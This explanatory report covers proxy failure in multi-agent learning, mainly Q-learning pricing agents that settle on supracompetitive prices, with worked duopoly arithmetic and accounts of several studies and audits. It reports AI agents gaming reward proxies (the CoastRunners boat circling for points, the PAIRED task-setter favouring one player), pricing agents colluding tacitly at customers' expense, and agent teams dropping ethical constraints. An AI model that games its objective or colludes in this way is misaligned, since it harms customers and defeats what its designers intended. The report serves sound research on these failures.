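# Proxy failure in multi-agent learning: how agents that each maximise their own profit produce outcomes no designer asked for

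## Proxy objectives, and what changes when several agents learn at once

Proxy failure in multi-agent learning occurs when several programs each get better at the objective they were given, but together produce a result that nobody specified. Each program, called an agent, chooses actions, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. The best-studied case is pricing. Firms instruct software to set prices that maximise profit, and the software can settle on prices well above competitive levels, although nobody told it to cooperate with a rival. Understanding what kind of failure this is requires Goodhart's law, which is an idea about measurement, and some elementary economics of markets with few sellers.

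### One optimiser and an imperfect score

People who train an agent can seldom express what they want in a form that a program can maximise, so they use a proxy objective, something measurable that tends to go along with it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap formally. A proxy r̃ is misspecified whenever it fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective r\*. This may do no harm for a long time, since a weak optimiser mostly finds improvements that raise both quantities, but a strong one reaches the outcomes on which the two rankings disagree.

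Goodhart's law is the general claim that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, made the narrower claim that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once somebody relies on it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a proxy and the optimiser's intended goal. They distinguish four kinds, one of which involves a second agent with goals of its own. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* tested the law on agents that learn by trial and error, across a wide range of simulated environments. Optimising the proxy often improved performance on the true objective up to a critical point, then lowered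 it.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the standard example, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough and trained the agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

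In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such incidents, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this reward hacking or specification gaming, in which the agent discovers an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. They also point out that if the CoastRunners course had lacked a lagoon, or its targets had been elsewhere, the agent would probably never have learned to go in circles, and the same score would have seemed a good proxy. Whether an objective is safe to maximise therefore depends on the environment as well as on the objective.

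### What other learners add

A single agent can learn in an environment that stays fixed. Once a second learning agent enters, the score each action earns depends on what the other agent has learned so far, and each agent's learning affects the other's. A designer may therefore test an objective against one population of rivals, find nothing wrong, and get a bad result against another.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that capable agents that are faithful to the people they act for can still produce a disastrous joint outcome, however similar their objectives. The kind of failure depends on what people wanted from the group. If they wanted cooperation, the agents can miscoordinate despite sharing a goal, or come into conflict because their goals differ. In a market, where the aim is competition, the agents fail by cooperating.

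Individually harmless actions can add up to harm, most simply when their total passes a threshold that no agent can see. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, models agents that each raise their own variable. The sum benefits everyone up to some level and harms everyone above it, but no single agent can observe it. In his example of overfishing across regions, each fleet sees its local stock but not the combined catch, and the fish population collapses once that catch is too large. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes the same structure among language-model agents that draw on a shared reserve. Each withdrawal meets an agent's current demand, and the damage comes from the accumulated withdrawals.

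High prices do not quite fit Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure, which applies when an agent's behaviour harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. Sellers who keep prices high profit from doing so, and the losses fall on their customers, who have no agent acting for them. Hammond and colleagues recount a different case from 2011, in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. That price helped nobody, so the case has little in common with profitable high prices, and Manheim reasonably treats it as a threshold failure.

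A closer parallel to the pricing case comes from machine-learning research. Dharna and colleagues recount what happened with PAIRED, a training method in which one program sets tasks for two others. The task-setter's reward is the gap between the two players' scores, on the reasoning that a task only one player can do must be hard but not impossible. This reasoning holds only if the task-setter treats both players alike. When the researchers tried the method on a simulated robot, the task-setter appeared to tell the players apart and applied noticeably stronger forces to one of them, which widened the gap without helping any of the agents learn. The researchers never fully established how it told them apart. The gap was a sound measure as long as the agents did not help one another, but the reward gave two of them a reason to do so.

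Some evidence suggests that good behaviour in single agents does not generally carry over to groups. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared individual language models with teams of them on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at following ethical specifications, partly because members working on a narrow sub-problem dropped constraints that applied to the whole task. This evidence is limited. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that individual alignment guarantees nothing about groups, but concedes that studies in this area use different notions of alignment and that none shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. A group's failure may therefore come from flaws its members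 already had, which became visible when they worked together. The pricing example avoids this problem because one can write down each agent's objective exactly and see that the agent achieves it.

### Three designers

A Goodhart effect requires a goal that somebody intends, so it matters whose goal is meant. In an online market, at least three parties can claim to have designed something.

A firm that deploys a pricing agent tells it to maximise profit. Apart from fines and reputation, this proxy is very close to the firm's actual goal. The platform that runs the market sets the rules for how sellers see and change prices, and it wants a working market that buyers and sellers return to. Lawmakers want competition because it keeps prices near costs.

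The platform and the lawmaker let sellers pursue profit because a seller with rivals usually has to offer customers a better deal to earn it. Profit-seeking is thus the market designer's proxy for the actual goal of serving customers, and it works only while rivals undercut each other. Hammond and colleagues likewise write that efficiency in markets results from competition, not cooperation. If one company owned every product, we would not expect its pursuit of profit to lower prices. With learning agents, competition might weaken even if the number of owners stays the same.

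### Two sellers, two prices

An example small enough to compute by hand shows how far profit and welfare can come apart. Its numbers are the baseline market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built for their experiments with learning sellers. Two firms sell similar products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. Firm *i* charges the price p_i, and the share of potential customers who buy from it is

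q_i = e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p_1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p_2)/0.25) + 1)

Economists call this logit demand. The 2 stands for the quality of the product, and the lone 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying from neither firm. The 0.25 measures how much customers' tastes differ, and customers switch more readily when it is smaller. At 0.25, a price cut of 0.1 multiplies a firm's numerator by about 1.49, so they switch quite readily. A firm's profit is (p_i − 1) × q_i. All the figures derived below are calculated from these formulas, not taken from experiments.

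If a seller takes its rival's price as given, raising its own price earns more on each sale but loses some sales. These two effects balance where the margin over cost equals 0.25/(1 − q_i). When both sellers satisfy this condition, each charges about 1.473, sells to 47.1 percent of customers and earns about 0.223. At this competitive price, the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, neither seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. The price is above cost because the products differ a little and some customers will pay extra for the one they prefer.

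If the sellers instead chose prices to maximise their combined profit, the balancing condition would become a margin of 0.25/(1 − q_1 − q_2), and the common price would rise to about 1.925, the monopoly price, at which each earns about 0.337. The two conditions differ only in the denominator. A seller on its own counts a customer who switches to the rival as lost, while the pair together lose only customers who leave the market altogether, so they charge more.

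If one seller charges 1.473 and the other charges 1.925, the seller with the lower price gets 77.8 percent of customers and earns about 0.368. The seller with the higher price gets 12.8 percent and earns about 0.118. If each seller can choose only between these two prices, there are four possible outcomes.

| Profit per round (arithmetic) | Seller B charges 1.473 | Seller B charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
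| **Seller A charges 1.473** | A 0.223, B 0.223 | A 0.368, B 0.118 |
| **Seller A charges 1.925** | A 0.118, B 0.368 | A 0.337, B 0.337 |

If B charges the high price, A earns 0.368 by undercutting and 0.337 by matching it. If B charges the low price, A earns 0.223 by matching it and 0.118 by staying high. The low price is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both charge 1.473 and earn 0.223, although both would have earned 0.337 had they stayed high. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has a choice that is better whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both make it. The dilemma keeps prices low for customers, and the market designer's proxy depends entirely on it.

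A standard result for logit demand gives the consumers' gain per potential customer, in units of money, as 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the demand formula. This gain is zero when there are no sellers, because the denominator is then 1. Total welfare is the consumers' gain plus the two firms' profits.

| Price both sellers charge (arithmetic) | Customers who buy | Consumers' gain | Combined profit | Total welfare |
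|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 (equal to cost) | 99.1% | 1.176 | 0 | 1.176 |
| 1.473 (competitive) | 94.3% | 0.715 | 0.446 | 1.161 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 73.0% | 0.327 | 0.675 | 1.002 |

Competition between two sellers leaves total welfare within about 1 percent of the best attainable figure, so the proxy works very well here. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises profit by 51 percent and lowers total welfare by about 14 percent. Consumers lose 0.388, of which the sellers gain 0.229. The remaining 0.159 is value lost from purchases that no longer happen, because more than a fifth of all potential customers now go without a product that many of them value above its cost of 1.

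In the terms of Wang and colleagues, profit and total welfare rank these two outcomes in opposite orders. From the lawmaker's point of view, the sellers' objective is therefore misspecified, and only the undercutting hid this. For each firm nothing has gone wrong, because its profit has risen. The effect on the platform depends on how it earns its money. With a fixed fee per sale, it would lose about 23 percent of its income at the monopoly price. With a percentage of sellers' revenue, it would gain about 1 percent, since revenue rises from 1.389 to 1.405, and so it would have no immediate financial reason to notice a problem.

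The 14 percent figure is specific to this example and should not be applied to real markets. Cost and quality are fixed here, whereas real firms also pursue profit by cutting costs and improving products, which may benefit customers even where prices are high. The loss also depends on the taste parameter. The example does show that two agents can both achieve exactly what their owners asked and still leave the market as a whole worse off.

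Calvano and colleagues measure how far sellers have travelled from one benchmark to the other with the profit gain,

Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π̄ is the average profit per firm, π_N the profit at the competitive price and π_M the profit at the monopoly price. It equals 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. It is easy to read as a measure of harm, and it is not quite that. Two sellers who both charge about 1.62 earn 0.280 each, a profit gain of one half, by arithmetic from the same formulas. At that price consumers have suffered about 36 percent of the loss that full monopoly pricing would inflict on them, and total welfare has fallen by only about 15 percent of the full amount. Most of the waste comes in the last stretch towards the monopoly price, where sellers gain comparatively little by going further.

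### Repetition, and two meanings of collusion

The prisoner's dilemma above describes a single meeting, but sellers in a market meet every day. Game theorists call a sequence of such meetings a repeated game. In a repeated game, sellers can base today's price on what happened yesterday, and this changes what it is rational to do.

Suppose that each seller follows a simple rule: charge 1.925 so long as the other has always done so, and charge 1.473 for ever after the first departure. The name for this rule is the grim trigger. Whether undercutting pays now depends on how much a seller values the future, and a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 expresses this: a unit of profit in the next round is worth δ units today. Going along yields π_M in every round, worth π_M/(1 − δ) in total. Undercutting yields a larger profit π_D once and π_N in every later round, worth π_D + δπ_N/(1 − δ). Going along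 is at least as good when

δ ≥ (π_D − π_M) / (π_D − π_N)

With the two prices in the table, π_D is 0.368 and the threshold is about 0.21. A seller free to choose any price can earn more by undercutting to about 1.66, its best single-round reply to 1.925. This earns it about 0.412 and raises the threshold to about 0.39. That threshold is again calculated by arithmetic, and it agrees with the figure of about 40 percent that Calvano and colleagues report. Their simulated sellers use a discount factor of 0.95, far above the threshold, which makes keeping the price at 1.925 worth 6.75 and undercutting worth 4.65.

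The high price is now an equilibrium, because neither seller can gain by departing from its rule while the other keeps to its own. There are very many other equilibria. In one, both sellers charge 1.473 in every round regardless of history, since a seller whose rival does this can do no better than match it. At a discount factor of 0.95, the same threat also supports every common price between the two, and arrangements in which one seller does better than the other. Folk theorems show that in repeated games, when players are patient enough, almost any division of profits that gives each player more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues cite proofs by Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian that folk theorems also hold for players who recall only a limited stretch of the past, as pricing software would.

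The instruction to maximise profit therefore does not determine the price. An agent can follow it perfectly at 1.473 or at 1.925, depending on what its rival has learned to do. In theory, a threat of punishment works only if sellers remember something of past prices, so that they can tell when to punish, and give future profit some weight, so that punishment deters them. Experiments are needed to find out which of the many equilibria, if any, a pair of learning programs will reach. The first well-known experiments used a simple learning method called Q-learning.

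Those experiments started an argument over the meaning of "collusion". Some writers, including some computer scientists, use the word whenever prices end up above the competitive level. Many economists define it more narrowly. Calvano and colleagues, following the economist Joseph Harrington, reserve it for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. High prices without such a scheme are merely supracompetitive, a term for any price above the competitive level, whatever the cause.

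The narrower meaning matters in practice because it excludes high prices that firms have good reason to correct. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, who found that learning sellers restricted their output, which raises prices, and called this collusion. The restriction was even larger among sellers that had no memory and gave no weight to future profit. Such sellers cannot sustain a threat, so the high prices may have come from programs that had failed to learn their best strategy. A program like that forgoes profit, which gives its owner good reason to replace it. Where punishment keeps the price high, each program is already doing about as well as it can against the other, so neither firm would gain by replacing its own.

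Collusion can also be classed as explicit or tacit, depending on how the sellers arrived at their understanding. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes tacit collusion as the ability of a few sellers to coordinate on higher prices or profits, at consumers' expense, without any explicit agreement. It notes that the law treats the two kinds differently, and Calvano and colleagues say that antitrust policy currently typically targets only explicit agreements. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will work for software, because programs may communicate in ways that look nothing like a conversation and it is hard to ascribe intentions to them. Two programs that reach a price of 1.925 by trial and error, and keep it there by the threat of a price war, may never exchange a message or break an existing rule.

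## Q-learning sellers in a simulated market

A program that uses Q-learning estimates, from trial and error alone, how much each of its possible actions is worth. Christopher Watkins proposed the method in 1989 for a single decision-maker in an environment with fixed rules. Calvano and colleagues used it for both sellers in the two-firm market described above, to see which of the many possible prices the two programs would reach. They chose it over newer methods because it has few parameters, each with a clear economic meaning, and because it shares its architecture with the more sophisticated programs that reached superhuman play at Go.

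### A table of estimates

A Q-learning seller keeps a table. Each row stands for a state, which here means the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. Each column stands for a price the seller could charge now. The number in a cell, its Q-value, is the seller's running estimate of the total discounted profit it will make if it charges that price in that state and picks the best-looking price ever after. At the end of each period the seller revises a single cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it chose:

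new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next state)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor from the repeated game. The bracketed term is a new estimate, equal to the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the next state.

One update is easy to do by hand if each seller can charge only 1.473 or 1.925. The table then has four rows and two columns. Calvano and colleagues start every cell at the value its price would have if the rival chose at random for ever. With δ at 0.95, that makes the low price worth 5.91 in every state and the high price 4.55. Suppose both sellers charged 1.925 last period and both do so again. Seller A earns 0.337 and finds itself in the same state as before, where the highest Q-value is still the 5.91 of the low price. With α at 0.15, the cell for the high price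 becomes

0.85 × 4.55 + 0.15 × (0.337 + 0.95 × 5.91) = 4.76

The high price's estimate has risen from 4.55 to 4.76, but the low price's is still higher. By the same arithmetic, this experience would have to recur 22 times before the high price had the higher estimate, assuming the low price's estimate stayed the same. From then on, the high price's estimate would climb towards 6.74, the value of both sellers charging 1.925 forever.

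A seller that always chose the price that looked best would never start those 22 trials, so it also has to explore. It picks a price at random with probability ε and otherwise chooses the one with the highest Q-value. Calvano and colleagues let ε shrink over time as e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods elapsed. In their main setting β is 0.000004, so a seller still picks at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, 14 percent after 500,000 and about 2 percent after a million.

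A theorem guarantees that a single learner's choices converge to the best possible ones if it keeps trying every action in every state while its exploration fades. The theorem requires that the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of consequences, which isn't true when a rival is also learning. In the example, what seller A gains by charging 1.925 depends on how often B charges 1.925 too. Early on, B does so about half the time because it is mostly choosing at random. If B later settles on undercutting, A's estimates still reflect B's earlier behaviour. B's estimates of A become outdated in the same way. No theorem guarantees that two such sellers will settle, or that either will be responding well to the other if they do. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran the simulation and checked both points afterwards.

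### What the sellers settled on

Each seller could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43, just below the competitive price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price. With a memory of one period, that gives 225 states and a table of 3,375 cells. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of 100 learning rates and 100 values of β. They counted a session as settled once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods in a row.

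Nearly all sessions settled, but this took from about 400,000 to several million periods, depending on how long exploration lasted. Calvano and colleagues note that this would amount to several years or more even if each period lasted only a few minutes.

The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent across the full parameter range, and 85 percent in the main setting, with α at 0.15. In 28 percent of sessions, both sellers settled on the same constant price, most often 1.78. In another 37 percent, each seller held a constant price but the two prices differed. In the rest, prices cycled, usually over two periods.

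In about half of the sessions, the sellers reached a Nash equilibrium on the path of play, meaning that each responded as well as it could to the other in the states that arose once they had settled. In the other sessions they came close. Calvano and colleagues measure the shortfall by the Q-loss, the percentage of attainable profit that a seller forgoes. It averaged 0.2 percent on the path of play and 1.8 percent over all 225 states, most of which never arise after a pair has settled. The sessions that reached equilibrium had almost exactly the same profit gain as the rest, so the high prices do not seem to come from the sessions in which learning went wrong.

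### Impatience, forgetfulness and more rivals

If threats of punishment hold the price up, taking away the sellers' memory or their concern for future profit should bring it down. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor, which sets how much sellers value future profit, the profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent at a discount factor of 0.35. That is close to the competitive outcome, because the exact competitive price is not among the 15 on offer, and two sellers charging the next price up would already show a gain of about 12 percent. Below 0.35 the gain rose slightly, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to the discount factor also changing how fast new experience displaces old. Sellers with no memory reached a gain of 18.5 percent.

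These sellers priced nearly competitively when competition was the only equilibrium, unlike those in Waltman and Kaymak's older simulation. A general inability to learn is therefore unlikely to explain high prices in other settings.

Adding sellers weakened the effect but did not remove it. The profit gain was 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four. The gain fell partly because learning was harder, since the table grows to about 50,000 cells with three sellers and over 750,000 with four while exploration fades at the same rate. With more exploration, the gain with three sellers reached 75 percent. In early laboratory experiments, human sellers often sustained high prices in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours, although results from later experiments are less clear.

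In one variation, Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. The profit gain was still 57 to 58 percent, but the rivals' reaction now made a price cut unprofitable in fewer than half of the sessions. They treat random entry and exit as the case that hinders collusion most. The result is also an early sign that profits can stay high even when punishment mostly fails to deter price cuts.

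### The forced price cut

To see what kept prices high in the main setting, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair of sellers had settled and then overrode one of them for a single period. They made it charge the price that would earn it the most in that period, given the rival's price. Both sellers then went back to following their own tables.

When one seller in a pair that had settled at 1.78 cut its price, the rival lowered its own price in the next period by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. The seller that had made the cut also stayed below 1.78 in that period, charging slightly more than its rival on average. Both then raised their prices back to 1.78, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced that seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent. Across all sessions of the main setting, cutting the price did not raise the seller's profit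 in about 95 percent of cases.

Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment followed by forgiveness. The grim trigger never appeared in their sessions because, they explain, a seller that is still exploring would eventually cut its price by accident and trap both sellers in a permanent price war. The learned response was also milder than it could have been, since prices stayed above the competitive level throughout.

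Two further findings support interpreting the rival's response as punishment. After one seller was made to cut its price slightly, both sellers then charged even less than that reduced price, which would not be expected if prices were simply drifting back to their resting point. Across the range of parameters, the rival's price also tended to drop further when the profit gain was higher, with a correlation of 76 percent.

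Q-learning can produce an effective punishment for undercutting in simpler settings. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) studies a market simple enough that each learned strategy can be interpreted, and reports that the most successful programs learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating an action after a good result and changing it after a bad one. In the two-price market above, a seller following this strategy charges 1.925 if both sellers charged the same price last time and 1.473 if they did not. A rival that undercuts this seller earns 0.368 instead of 0.337 in that period, then 0.223 in the next, when both charge the low price, before both return to the high price. At a discount factor of 0.95, this works out to a net loss of 0.077, and a longer sequence of price cuts does no better. It is disputed whether sellers with 15 prices learn anything as orderly.

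### Objections to the punishment reading

The price war and recovery do not by themselves show that the sellers are using a punishment scheme. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the market to two prices so that they could characterise the equilibria exactly. They show that non-collusive strategies can produce the same price pattern after a forced cut. In their simulations, a substantial share of the high prices did not come from collusive equilibria.

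The journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in June 2026, also argues that Q-learning takes so long to find collusive equilibria that they are irrelevant to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, the first 100 periods carry 99.4 percent of the weight in a seller's objective, but the algorithm takes hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. A firm that valued profit this way would care almost only about the periods in which its program picks prices at random. The journal version adds that the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried did better than Q-learning. It also objects that both firms in the simulation adopt the same algorithm, with the same settings, at the same moment, which would itself suggest a cartel agreement.

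Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms would presumably train their software in a simulation before using it with customers, so the slow learning would cost them nothing. But a seller trained in private will meet a rival it has never played against. To test this, they split up settled pairs and matched each seller with a partner from another session, with exploration off but learning still on. The profit gain fell at once from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time, which can still mean tens of thousands of periods. They concluded that coordination was almost completely specific to the pair.

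Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran a stricter version, with 20 prices and the tables frozen. High prices consistently broke down between sellers that had not trained together, and the sellers priced roughly as they would in a single round. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the sellers had adapted to accidents of their training that do not recur elsewhere. When each seller could see only its own previous price, it had to learn simpler patterns, and for some market conditions these carried over to new partners. The researchers conclude that competition authorities should look for rival firms coordinating on the design of their software.

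In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) forced a seller's price up, which again led to an aggressive price war. They also found pairs of sellers that had settled on outcomes worse for them than competition and that punished any departure from those outcomes. Epivent and Lambin acknowledge that such behaviour can be an equilibrium, since a strategy can set low prices after every departure. It would still be odd in a human cartel, whose members have no reason to punish one that raises its price.

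### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, combined these tests on one large set of trained sellers. They trained 1,024 pairs in the 15-price market for two million periods each, then froze the tables and switched exploration off, so anything the sellers did afterwards came from what they had already learned.

The original result held up. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and in 1,006 both sellers returned to their earlier prices, after about five periods on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one seller up to the monopoly price of 1.925 instead. In 960 pairs the rival dropped its price, from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and the same recovery followed. This was not ordinary undercutting, because the rival's most profitable single-period reply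 would have been about 1.66. Calvano and colleagues had already mentioned in the appendix to their 2020 study that sellers also punished upward moves, though less harshly than large cuts.

The recovery has a simpler explanation than forgiveness. Once the tables are frozen, last period's two prices fully determine this period's two. There are only 225 possible combinations, so prices must eventually settle into a fixed pair or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, every starting point led to the same fixed prices or cycle, so the sellers would return to it after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had similarly found that 92 percent of their sessions returned from every possible state, and took this as evidence that cooperation was robust.

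To test how much of this behaviour comes from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave pairs of sellers Q-tables filled with random numbers and applied the same shocks. These untrained pairs returned exactly to their earlier prices 70 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for trained pairs, and took 14 periods rather than 5. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, but since untrained pairs usually return too, a return alone is weak evidence of a strategy.

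They also put each of the 2,048 sellers against a hand-written grim trigger, which started at a high price and would keep it for as long as the seller did. Within four periods 77 percent had undercut it, and they stayed in the resulting price war for good. A table of this size can hold a proper punishment rule, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed by writing two into it by hand. But the test does not rule out that the sellers had learned a punishment that works only with their training partners. They had never met a grim trigger in training, and their coordination was already known not to extend to strangers.

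Re-pairing the frozen sellers confirmed that their coordination was narrow. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report the result with an index based on prices, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index fell 80 percent, from 0.669 between original partners to 0.134 between new partners. New partners that had previously settled on the same price did no better (0.138), so the sellers' behaviour away from that price failed to carry over. This index is not interchangeable with the profit gain, which is based on profits, because profit rises quickly just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. The demand formula allows a rough conversion between the two if we assume that both sellers charge the average price in every period.

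| Pairing | Price index, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Price it implies | Profit gain at that price (arithmetic) | Profit gain, Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original partners | 0.669 | 1.775 | 87% | 85% |
| New partners | 0.134 | 1.533 | 22% | about 20% at first |

The two studies agree closely when their results are in the same units. The audit's figure for coordination is lower, 0.67 against 0.85, almost entirely because it uses a different index.

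### What the best deviation earns

The audit's most important test was whether sellers in the original pairs could earn more by changing their prices. Cutting the price for one period and then returning to the old table did not raise profit in 92 percent of pairs, similar to the 2020 result. With 225 states, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could then compute exactly what a seller would earn if it knew its partner's entire frozen table and planned every later price accordingly. The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already earning the most they could, and only one pair consisted of two such sellers.

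That is hard to reconcile with an average shortfall of 0.2 percent and equilibrium in half of all sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the two numbers measure different things. On their reading, the Q-loss is what a seller would gain by changing one price and then returning to its own table, and the 0.2 percent figure covers only the states that arise on the path. They calculate their own number with the seller free to change every later price as well. If a seller cuts its price and then returns to its old table, following that table takes it into a price war. A seller that plans ahead can instead look up how its partner will reply to each combination of prices, choose prices that draw mild replies, and never return to the old table.

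Small gains can also accumulate. The average Q-loss over all states is 1.8 percent. If a seller could gain that much in every period, then at a discount factor of 0.95 the gains would add up to as much as 20 times that, or 36 percent, which would put 17.5 percent well within the possible range.

The narrower reading of the Q-loss may be wrong. The appendix to the 2020 study defines it as the distance from the payoff of a best response to the rival, which would make it the same quantity the audit computes. But the article itself describes the calculation as solving a system of linear equations. This fits the narrower reading better, because finding a full best response requires choosing among alternatives in every state, which linear equations alone cannot do.

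Training may also explain part of the gap. The audit stopped every pair at two million periods and restarted the market from random prices every 10,000 periods, while Calvano and colleagues waited for the strategies to stop changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs by the 2020 rule, the average gain from the best plan dropped to 10.4 percent. This is still about fifty times the reported Q-loss, but five pairs is a very small sample. Settling the question would require the same calculation on hundreds of pairs trained in the original way.

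If the larger figure is right, each firm could gain a good deal by replacing its program, so these sellers fail the test that was supposed to distinguish collusion from a mistake. To make that gain, however, a firm would need to know its rival's complete table, and the rival would have to keep using it. Neither is likely in a real market, so the high price might last even if nothing deterred undercutting. There is also some evidence for collusion, since prices fell towards the competitive level when Calvano and colleagues made their sellers impatient or forgetful. The audit does not explain this result, because it kept the discount factor at 0.95 and the memory at one period throughout.

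### High prices with or without a defence

There is no longer serious doubt that Q-learning sellers who train together end up with high prices. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* reports that this also happens when sellers take turns setting prices instead of moving at the same time, although when there are many prices to choose from, two such sellers tend towards cycles in which they charge different amounts.

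How high the prices go is less certain. In the audit, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.24 with 100. By the same rough conversion, an index of 0.24 is a profit gain of about 37 percent, while Calvano and colleagues found a gain of 70 percent with 100 prices. The audit's fixed training time may explain the difference, because the Q-table has far more cells to fill when there are more prices.

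Researchers do not agree on whether the threat of punishment sustains these high prices. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that it may or may not, in principle. Some learned Q-tables amount to a grim trigger, while in other cases sellers keep prices high only because they never learned that undercutting is profitable.

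## Sellers that reach high prices without punishing rivals

A seller that has never learned that undercutting would raise its profit does not need the threat of punishment to keep its price high. This is hard to study with Q-learning sellers because they remember last period's prices and so could be punishing one another. Other researchers have used programs that do not remember past prices, give no weight to future profit, or do not observe rivals' prices. Some of these programs also settle on prices well above the competitive level.

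### Prices that nobody tests

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared two ways of learning from a period's sales. An asynchronous learner updates its profit estimate only for the price it charged. A synchronous learner also works out what every other price would have earned and updates those estimates too. In a simple market, synchronous learning could lead to competitive prices and asynchronous learning to prices near the monopoly level. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, an earlier version of the work, this happens when the sellers give future profit no weight, so the prospect of punishment can't deter either from cutting its price.

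The two-price market from the start of the report shows how this can happen when two sellers have no memory and care only about the current period, so each keeps a single estimate per price. Both charge 1.925 and earn 0.337. Each last tried 1.473 when the other was charging it too, so its estimate for that price is 0.223. Charging 1.473 against a rival at 1.925 would earn 0.368. An asynchronous seller that has stopped experimenting never finds this out, because it stays at 1.925 as long as its estimate for 1.473 is below 0.337. A synchronous seller calculates the 0.368 after every period and moves its estimate towards it. With a learning rate of 0.15, the estimate passes 0.337 after ten periods and the seller undercuts. Its rival does the same, and both then stay at 1.473, since each can calculate that raising its price alone would earn only 0.118.

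The asynchronous sellers are stuck only because they stopped experimenting too early. A seller that tried the low price ten times while its rival stayed at 1.925 would reach the same conclusion as the synchronous seller. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found that Q-learning sellers do not keep prices high if they experiment enough, as Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) report in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*.

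To learn synchronously, a firm must know how much it would have sold at a price it did not charge, so it needs the rival's price and a good model of demand. Less information may be enough, since Asker and colleagues report that building simple economic reasoning into the asynchronous programs significantly changed their prices. For example, a seller that knows only that a lower price never loses customers could infer from its sales at 1.925 that a price of 1.90 would have earned at least 0.328, even if 1.90 did badly the last time the seller tried it.

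### Errors that move together

A seller can test low prices and still fail to learn that undercutting is profitable if its rival tests them at the same time. If two sellers in the two-price market always charge the same price as each other, they see only two of the four possible outcomes, both high or both low, and they earn more when both prices are high. They never see what one seller would gain by undercutting the other.

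Sellers can raise their prices at the same time without communicating. Suppose both start by estimating a profit of 0.30 from the low price and 0.26 from the high price. Both charge the low price, earn 0.223 and lower their estimate for it. At a learning rate of 0.15, that estimate drops below 0.26 after five periods for both sellers, so both switch to the high price in the sixth. They then earn 0.337, which raises their estimate for the high price. This outcome depends on both switching in the same period. If one seller switched a period before the other, it would earn 0.118 and immediately return to the low price.

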